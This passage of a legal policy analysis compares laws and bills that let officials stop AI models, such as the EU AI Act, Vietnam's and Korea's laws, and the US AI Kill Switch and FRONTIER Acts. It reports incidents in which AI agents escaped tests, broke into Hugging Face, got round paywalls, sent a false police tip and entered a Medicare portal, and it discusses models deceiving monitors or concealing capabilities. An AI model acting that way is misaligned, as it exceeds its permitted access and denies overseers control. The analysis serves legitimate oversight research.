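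Regular reporting would be easier too, because regulators would not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could disclose, at fixed intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it trains, stores or uses. It would also report major risky decisions between those dates. The regular disclosures would resemble a bank's quarterly figures.

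Companies might divide their research among subsidiaries to avoid a spending threshold. Banking law already deals with this through tests of common control, and such manoeuvres would be easy to notice in an industry this small. A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict rules on possessing and using powerful models might become necessary, but they fear such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

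### Designation as critical infrastructure

Dependence on AI has led to calls for governments to designate it as critical infrastructure, but the United States has not done so. It recognises 16 critical sectors, such as energy and water, and MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division* still gave that number in November 2026.

The regulatory status of data centres is ambiguous. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, told a House subcommittee in April that they were components of the existing communications and information technology sectors. At the same hearing, Representative Andy Ogles complained that it was unclear under the current framework which agency was responsible for them (ClearanceJobs, *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026)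 also found that the industry had no designation of its own and no federal agency to lead a response to an attack.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit group, wants AI to be designated a new critical infrastructure sector. It argues that the weaknesses cross company boundaries, so no company can defend against them alone (ARI, 2026). The sector would include model developers, data centres, chip makers and the businesses that deliver AI to customers. The group wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already manages eight sectors, to lead it (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a bureaucratic turf war. In November, CISA was missing from the White House's AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA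 is conspicuously missing*).

Designating AI as critical infrastructure in the United States would not by itself let officials override a company's management, because Congress would still have to write the triggers for intervention. Johnson lists benefits of designation such as security software, help with responding to incidents and intelligence about threats, often free. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes CISA as a coordinator of partnerships between government and business. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports designation but warns against making it a "regulatory hammer".

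Other countries attach more legal duties to critical infrastructure, but they have concentrated on data centres. Australia's Act covers some data storage and processing businesses, so the government might be able to use Part 3A at a data centre that served an AI developer. Britain declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make them an essential service under cyber security law. According to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, this would match the coverage of the EU's NIS2 Directive.

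The British bill sets its threshold at 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts for a data centre that a company uses only for its own needs. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the operators, including foreign ones that provide the service in Britain. But an American data centre could run a model for a London hospital without falling under these rules. No government is known to have designated frontier AI developers themselves as critical infrastructure.

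### What legislation can change

Legislators could remove some of these differences by requiring licences, placing duties on data-centre owners, and creating a form of special administration for essential AI services. Licensing would burden new companies most, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

The state's conflicting interests are harder to remove, but Congress has reduced a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished it and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After a comparable reform for AI, the government would still be a customer, but the agency that wanted to buy a model would no longer decide whether to stop it.

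Frontier AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Legislators can only partly make up for this by requiring all developers to run the same tests and report the results on time, because they cannot ensure that the tests predict harm. Banking law shows that a threshold can remain in force long after regulators have learned its weaknesses.

A statute cannot retrieve model weights that have spread across the internet, prevent dangerous capabilities from emerging during training or bind a foreign government that does not agree to it. A legislature also cannot create experienced staff quickly, although regulators can recruit and train people over several years. These limits are a reason to set early triggers for modest orders, such as a demand for test results, stronger protection for weights or a pause in one training run. If officials have to wait for serious harm, others may already have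 the model, and even a successful government takeover might leave officials with nobody to run the company.

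## Triggers in AI laws already enacted

The European Union, Vietnam, South Korea and China have each given officials some power to suspend an AI service or take a model off the market. American states have mostly made developers report what has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, matters most to frontier developers because it contains the only binding stop provision Perez found that is aimed at general-purpose models themselves.

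### From an alert to a withdrawal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. *Article 90*, which the Commission publishes online, lets a panel of independent scientists send the office a "qualified alert". The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's category for the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel. An alert needs a majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so 31 would have to agree. An alert lets the Commission use its powers to assess the matter but doesn't require it to.

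The Commission can also act without an alert. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying with the Act. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert, which implies that an alert is not required. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to examine it.

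Detailed rules under the EU AI Act for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It is unclear how fast the Commission could act in an emergency. The draft rules included interim measures for urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, but the institute's summary of the final version lists none.

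The power to intervene comes in *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

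The Act oddly attaches the weakest condition to the most severe measure. Read literally, it would let the Commission withdraw a model without the evaluation required before ordering a new safeguard. Banking law, by contrast, allows harsher orders only as a bank's capital ratios worsen. A developer could reply that withdrawal is never "necessary" if a safeguard would be enough. It could also cite the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which presents all these measures as ways to enforce developers' obligations. On that reading, the Commission would have to find a breach before using any of them.

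The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This resembles the bargaining before Fable 5's return, except that a formal decision would record the company's promises.

Perez points out that "request" is a misleading word, because a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the developer's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 93 has no such fault requirement, so a blameless developer could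 have to withdraw a model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These enforcement powers became available on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and says the AI Office may use formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

The office used those powers within the month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Other questions went to companies that had not published detailed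 summaries of their training data.

The Commission then asked about that summer's escapes from test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission approached both companies in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that the AI Office had just sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred in Europe. Both companies had been filing incident reports, she said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), but the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press.

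It is disputed whether the Act covers a model still in testing, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during tests but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research.

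The official's reading lets the Commission respond to real damage, but it leaves coverage to luck, because a careless test falls outside the Act if the developer catches the agent just before it gets out. Article 93's strongest measure, recall, is also a poor fit for such cases because the model was never released. The Commission might restrict a later release in Europe, but that would not end a test in California.

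In September a Commission spokesperson said that a model could be restricted or recalled in extreme cases and that the Commission was building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information". There is no public sign that it has evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a measure under Article 93 or fined a developer under the Act.

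### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, uses incidents as its main trigger. As Perez describes it, Article 12 requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and notifying the authorities. State agencies may also require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary". Unlike Australia's minister, they don't first have to find that the company is unwilling or unable to act. This makes the power quicker to use, but officials could also use it against a company that is already dealing with the problem.

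Systems already running when the Vietnamese law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authorities can suspend or end a system's operation if they determine that it poses a risk of serious harm, even if it has not yet caused any.

South Korea has two laws with different triggers. One, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". A developer, provider or user that receives the request must comply unless it has good cause not to. This trigger dates from 2020 and is similar to the English one for closing a kitchen. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown from a company that never built one. Perez also doubts that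 a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated body behind it, could work in an emergency.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, supports research into building such a shutdown function. It also lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties after an investigation has found one. One of these duties is to assign people to oversee high-impact AI. A company that had neglected this duty might satisfy the order by appointing someone, without switching anything off.

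China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, aim mainly to control information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it, remove it and correct the cause, for instance by retraining the model. Regulators can issue warnings, circulate criticism of the provider and order corrections by a deadline. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the circumstances are serious. The second condition acts as a catch-all because regulators can use it even when a provider is willing to cooperate.

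In July 2026 China added rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators may suspend user registration, and may order the whole service to stop if the provider refuses to correct a problem.

### American laws on reporting

California and New York have defined events that could serve as triggers, but their laws require developers to report these events rather than authorize the government to intervene. Under both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, a critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

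Developers must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services under California's law and to an office within the Department of Financial Services under New York's. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an authority with jurisdiction within 24 hours. Neither statute specifies what the recipient must do next or authorizes it to interrupt the model. A developer faces a civil penalty for failing to report, but it can meet its reporting duty by reporting on time, even if it leaves the model running.

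This restraint has some merit. Perez notes that neither state ensures that the office receiving the report has the technical knowledge to respond, and an office without that knowledge might make poor decisions if it had the power to halt models. The reports could help officials learn what these incidents look like, and a legislature could later authorize intervention using a definition that developers already know. Until then, officials who receive an alarming report have to look for authority to act in some other law. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on audits and reports, though Perez did not survey it.

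### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez surveyed national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and companies' safety frameworks. He looked for three kinds of binding provision: those that let a public authority order a halt, those that require a private party to carry one out, and those that require a system to be built so that it can be halted. He also recorded whether each provision applied to a running system, a service or its use, a product's presence on the market, or a decision to develop or deploy a model. He counted orders to end a violation if complying might mean withdrawing the system, but he did not count suspensions of a single user's account.

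Six of the seven instruments that passed this test are the EU, Vietnamese, Korean and Chinese ones already described. The seventh, California's AI Transparency Act, applies when a company learns that a licensee has altered its generative AI system so that the system can no longer include a required disclosure about the origin of its output. The company must revoke that licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

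Perez found that only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's older law provide for stopping a system in operation. The EU Act assigns this task to private parties. A business that uses a system classed as high-risk must suspend it in some circumstances, and its staff must have a stop button or something similar, which no public authority has the right to use.

Seven out of forty is a low proportion, partly because of what else is in the sample. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and another nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, which cannot give an official legal power. Excluding those nine, the three international texts, Trump's executive order and the White House accord leaves 26 laws and regulations. The seven make up just over a quarter of these.

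Perez's definitions also leave out laws that can stop an AI system but were written for another purpose, such as the export rules that Commerce invoked against Fable 5. Vehicle codes are another example, and they can be stricter than anything in the seven. Perez cites a mandatory trigger in Texas, where the state "shall" suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in safe condition. His survey is good evidence that legislatures have written few stopping powers specifically for AI, but weaker evidence about how easily a government could stop a model under existing laws.

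### Breach, risk and incident

The powers in these laws depend on a breach of duty, an assessment of risk, or an incident that has already happened.

| Provision | Condition | Type of trigger | Possible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93(1)(a) | Failure to meet Article 53 or 54 | Breach | Comply |
| EU, Article 93(1)(b) | Serious concern after an evaluation | Risk | Mitigate the risk |
| EU, Article 93(1)(c) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Unclear | Restrict, withdraw or recall |
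| Vietnam, Article 12 | Serious incident | Incident | Suspend, recall or reassess |
| Vietnam, Article 35 | Risk of serious harm from an older system | Risk | Suspend or terminate |
| Korea, 2020 provision | Imminent harm to life or body | Risk | Emergency shutdown |
| Korea, 2026 Act | Violation of safety duties | Breach | Cease or correct |
| China, Interim Measures | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Mainly breach | Suspend the service |

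A developer could meet every legal duty, and researchers could still discover that its model can guide an amateur through sabotaging a waterworks. If nobody has tried this yet, officials cannot intervene under a trigger that requires a breach, and must wait for an attack under one that requires an incident. A risk trigger would let them act before an attack, provided that a word like "imminent" or "serious" does not set the bar too high.

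A risk trigger gives officials the most room for error because they have no agreed measure of danger. They might withdraw a useful model over a threat that turns out to be minor, and the developer could not have predicted that decision from the law. A breach trigger is more predictable, since the company knows its duties beforehand, but a breach may have little to do with danger. Under the EU Act, for example, persistent paperwork failures can lead a national authority to restrict or recall a high-risk system. An incident is usually easier to prove than a risk, but officials who wait for one may act too late.

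Some laws let the regulated company judge whether the trigger has been met. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, for instance, commits developers to withhold or withdraw a model if they decide its risks are unacceptable. Perez counts only two risk triggers that do not depend on the company's judgement: Korea's trigger for imminent harm and Vietnam's rule for older systems.

That count seems too low. Article 93(1)(b) of the EU Act depends on an evaluation by the AI Office or experts acting for the Commission. By Perez's own description, Article 82 also lets national authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. In both cases officials make the judgement, although they may have to rely heavily on tests that the developer designed and ran.

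## Triggers in proposed AI laws, tested on incidents of 2026

On 23 July 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills that would go further than the state reporting laws by letting an official order a developer to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security after certain incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department in response to certain risks. Neither had become law by the start of December, and both will lapse when the new Congress takes office on 3 January unless the present one passes them.

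### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). The bill has separate tests for the technology and the company. An AI system is a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

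California's SB 1047 also used a $100 million threshold. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but it relied on lawsuits by the state's attorney general and gave no official the power to order a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security and ignored where people were using a model. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917, which would not cover a cheap model that controls a chemical plant.

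A threshold based on price also shifts when prices change. Suppose training a model takes $120 million of computing at current prices. If cloud prices then fall by a quarter, the same computing costs $90 million. If officials applied the new price, the model would drop out of coverage even though it was no safer.

The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so it is slow to cover fast-growing AI companies. A company that sold its first model in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December would stay outside the Act until January 2028. The wording also seems to require the $500 million to come from a single system, so a developer that replaces its models every few months could earn billions without any one model reaching the threshold.

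Homeland Security could fix some of this. Through CISA, it would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering factors such as a system's capabilities and the cost to small businesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text does not give it that power. If the incidents were badly defined, Congress would have to amend the Act to correct them.

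### The four kinds of covered incident

An order depends on a "covered incident", which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
- conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
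- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only unintended conduct must cause harm to qualify. The sabotage item doesn't specify who must be responsible, so it could cover an engineer who disables the switch as well as a model that resists it. That seems sensible, because a system nobody can stop is equally dangerous either way.

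In a loss-of-control scenario, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. These examples follow the word "including", so the list is open, and on a literal reading the pursuit of any unintended goal is enough.

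Recent incidents suggest how broadly the Act's term "loss-of-control scenario" could apply. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* describes an October report in which Anthropic disclosed unintended behaviour by Claude during internal testing. One agent got round online paywalls, and another sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. If a customer's agent got round a paywall without being told to, the developer would arguably have to report a loss-of-control scenario to Homeland Security within 15 days. The exclusion for testing could keep the false tip out of the Act altogether, even though it reached a real police force.

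H.R. 9917 does not define "high-stakes context." The Homeland Security Act, which the bill would amend, does define critical infrastructure, and that definition covers systems vital to the United States. "High-stakes context" could also include a hospital ward, an election office or a trading desk. The vagueness matters little while the list of examples is open-ended, but if Congress made the list exhaustive, developers and officials would argue about this phrase first.

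"Concealment" is harder to apply. The word suggests hiding something on purpose, and the bill refers to a system's "intention", which nobody can observe directly. A model that writes its reasoning in a shorthand the monitoring software cannot follow may be evading the monitor, or its training may have rewarded brevity. The bill does not specify whether officials must show a purpose or only an effect, and it sets no minimum level of seriousness.

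### No order before an incident

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and then determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down.

Other parts of the bill mention risk, but they concern what a company must be able to do and do not let officials order it to act before an incident. Companies would need the ability to suspend an account that poses a risk of a covered incident. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring them to build in graduated measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability, for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk".

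The sponsors have described a wider power than the bill's text grants. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) refers to slowing or shutting down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Lieu said in October that it must be possible to turn off an AI system that has "capabilities you did not expect", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Under the text, an unexpected capability is a covered incident only if the system concealed it. Homeland Security therefore could not act merely because researchers found that a model on sale could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

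The same words may also make the power available for too long. An incident that a developer fixed a year ago still "has occurred", and the bill does not require continuing danger. A company would have to rely on the word "immediacy" to argue that a shutdown was no longer proportionate.

Lieu's main argument for the bill is that the federal government had to improvise in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. In an opinion article, Lieu calls the controls "a blunt trade instrument" and writes that officials had no defined risk thresholds or graduated options. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system.

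Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies, not the government, to control the kill switch. H.R. 9917 already gives the company control of the switch, so his objection is to the emergency order. FOX 13 Seattle also reports that Bill Gates thinks a kill switch is "not enough" and would prefer continuous, automated monitoring. The bill is weak on this point because it does not require companies to monitor their systems. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company "becomes aware" of it, so a developer that monitors less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

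In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu caucus chair, and he wanted a vote before the session ended. He also had some Republican support beyond Moran's. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed the idea of a kill switch in October.

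### Incidents and orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or has started to. It has no revenue test at this level, so it would cover even a laboratory that has never sold anything. Companies with large revenues and AI spending would have heavier duties. Officials would measure both amounts every month over the preceding three years. The Commerce Department could raise all these thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the coverage.

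The bill separates the events that a developer must report from the circumstances that justify an order. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model;
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, with the same limits on risk and testing as in California and New York.

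The definition of deception avoids the triviality problem in H.R. 9917, but officials would have to link a model's behaviour to a possible catastrophe, which may be hard to do from a single suspicious episode.

After a critical safety incident, the government mainly gets information. The developer must report the incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, and must alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the developer is in the largest class, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the Under Secretary can also demand a new assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that Commerce licenses.

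The Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order only after finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use by the developer. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

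The drafters seem to have made a mistake in defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm, so it can be present today even if the harm is ten years away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but Congress could settle the matter by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

The only compulsory link between the assessments and the emergency power is a referral by a verification organisation. If one determines that a model's safeguards are so inadequate that they pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Only the largest developers have to hire such an organisation, so there may be no one with a duty to refer an equally dangerous model from a smaller developer. Even after a referral, the Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have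 to.

Section 8(l) would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order that bypassed the procedure. The clause would not apply to officials who gave a different reason for restricting a model, unless the developer could show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real reason.

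The House sent the bill first to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, noted that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also override only weaker state laws, whereas the original would bar states from imposing new reporting, audit and transparency duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for her version in late November.

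### Bills to pause or license development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would instead pause work on advanced AI as soon as it became law. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that during the pause nobody could train or modify a system above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, or release one that was not already out. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules.

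This bill would stop development without requiring an incident or risk finding, so its only trigger is the one for restarting development. The pause would not depend on officials noticing a warning sign, but it would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones, and Congress could prolong it indefinitely by underfunding the department. Guthrie argues that a moratorium would be hard to enforce and that China would not stop. Lieu also opposes slowing development. Both versions were still in committee in November.

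Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, planned a bill with a trigger based on capability, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would ban models that can repeatedly improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. As of mid-November he had not introduced it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will enter the House in January, proposes safety standards with independent verification and fines, an approach closer to the FRONTIER Act than to a ban.

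The FRONTIER Act would in effect create a register of large developers. They could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee, which is close to licensing, but the bill gives Commerce no power to refuse a properly completed statement. Only the verification organisations would need a licence. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor H.R. 9917 would let the government appoint a developer's managers or nationalise the company.

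### The British shutdown amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding an emergency shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI backed his amendment. TechRound, relying on a Computer Weekly report, says the amendment would let ministers turn off data centres or AI systems that created a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. The risk could come from a cyberattack, a hostile state or an AI system able to attack computer networks by itself.

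The bill already contains a power to issue directions. When the government introduced it in November 2025, it said that ministers would be able to order regulated organisations to take specific, proportionate steps against a threat to national security, such as isolating high-risk systems. Because the bill would regulate data centres, a minister could probably use a direction to cut off machines running a dangerous model, but it is less certain that a direction could close a whole site.

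Sobel's trigger is stricter about severity, requiring a catastrophic risk, but it covers a wider range of dangers. His wording would include a model that threatened many lives without any hostile actor, which might not seem like a national-security matter. The amendment would also require monitoring and measures to reduce the risk before a data centre could resume operations, a requirement that Perez found missing from most AI rules.

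Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, argues the power would help if the government had reason to believe someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. Officials could then act before any harm occurred. They would still need evidence about an unreleased model, and a data-centre operator may know little about what its customers are training. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, supports emergency powers as a last resort but says that by the time a system has to be switched off entirely, people have already missed the warning signs.

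In May, TechRound noted that the government had not approved the amendment. Ministers are unlikely to support it because they object to switching AI off. They were still amending the bill in October.

### Four cases

The table applies the proposals to three incidents from 2026 and one hypothetical case. It assumes that each measure was in force and covered the company concerned. The British column also assumes that the model was running in a British data centre.

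| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Probably no order | Probably no report; order only if the risk is catastrophic | Order only if the risk is catastrophic |
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | Disputed, because it began in a test | Report within 72 hours; order possible | Order possible |
| OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal | Depends on whether the agent was under test | Report if OpenAI had lost control; order unlikely | Order unlikely |
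| Insolvency of a developer on which hospitals depend | No power | No power | No power |

Lieu cites the June directive as evidence that H.R. 9917 is necessary, but the bill probably would not have authorised an order in that case. Amazon's researchers had found the weakness by probing the model, which looks like structured testing, and nobody reported harm on the scale that the bill requires for unintended conduct. If criminals had used the same technique, officials could have argued that Fable 5 was disobeying its developer in a high-stakes context. But a model that does what its user wants is a strange example of lost control, and the bill has no separate item for a serious failure of safeguards.

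Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have had to connect the bypass to a possible disaster. Anthropic could have answered that several other models gave the same help, so it was already publicly available. A different clause weakens that answer, because it excludes risks from information available elsewhere only if the source is not another foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly capable AI model. The two clauses suggest different answers to whether a danger counts when every leading model shares it, and Congress should choose between them. Section 8(l) would not clearly have ruled out the June letter, because Commerce relied on the risk of military-intelligence use.

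The Hugging Face case is the most awkward for H.R. 9917. OpenAI said its test had prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks, and one of the models was still unreleased. The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, several days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so the drafters probably did not have such a case in mind.

Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not limit to controlled environments. Some exclusion is justified because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a developer that had to report it every time might test less. But this does not justify excluding damage outside the test, so Congress could exclude only events whose effects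 stay within the testing environment.

The bill would arguably cover OpenAI's unreleased model if it cost more than $100 million to develop. The text requires a company to offer a system to others, but does not require this of every system the company owns, and OpenAI already sells access to large models. A new laboratory with no customers would not be covered, even if its agents did the same thing. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only the systems that a company offers to others.

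The FRONTIER Act would have handled the reporting better, because it expressly covers internal use and its exclusion for tests applies only to deception. But it does not define loss of control, so a developer might claim that it never lost control of a model because it could still have cut the power. To justify an emergency order, Commerce could cite the fact that the agents were carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It would still have to show a material risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, which would be much easier while hundreds of agents were active than after OpenAI had contained them.

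In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. If this happened during an evaluation, the argument about structured testing would arise again. If the agent was working for a customer and entered the portal without permission, the incident would probably meet H.R. 9917's definition of loss of control. Yet an Australian portal is not obviously vital to the United States, so officials would have to call it "another high-stakes context" or rely on the general wording on unintended goals. A proportionate order might block that kind of access rather than withdraw the model. The FRONTIER Act would require a report if OpenAI had lost control of the agent, but its emergency power would apply only if the access threatened harm on a far larger scale.

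The insolvency case falls outside every proposal. Suppose a developer runs out of money and its cloud provider is about to cut off a model that hospitals use to schedule operations and check prescriptions. Patients might die, but the model would not have misbehaved. H.R. 9917 would require Homeland Security to consider backup systems and disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. Those rules would help hospitals if officials or the company stopped a dangerous model, but they would not provide money to pay the cloud provider.

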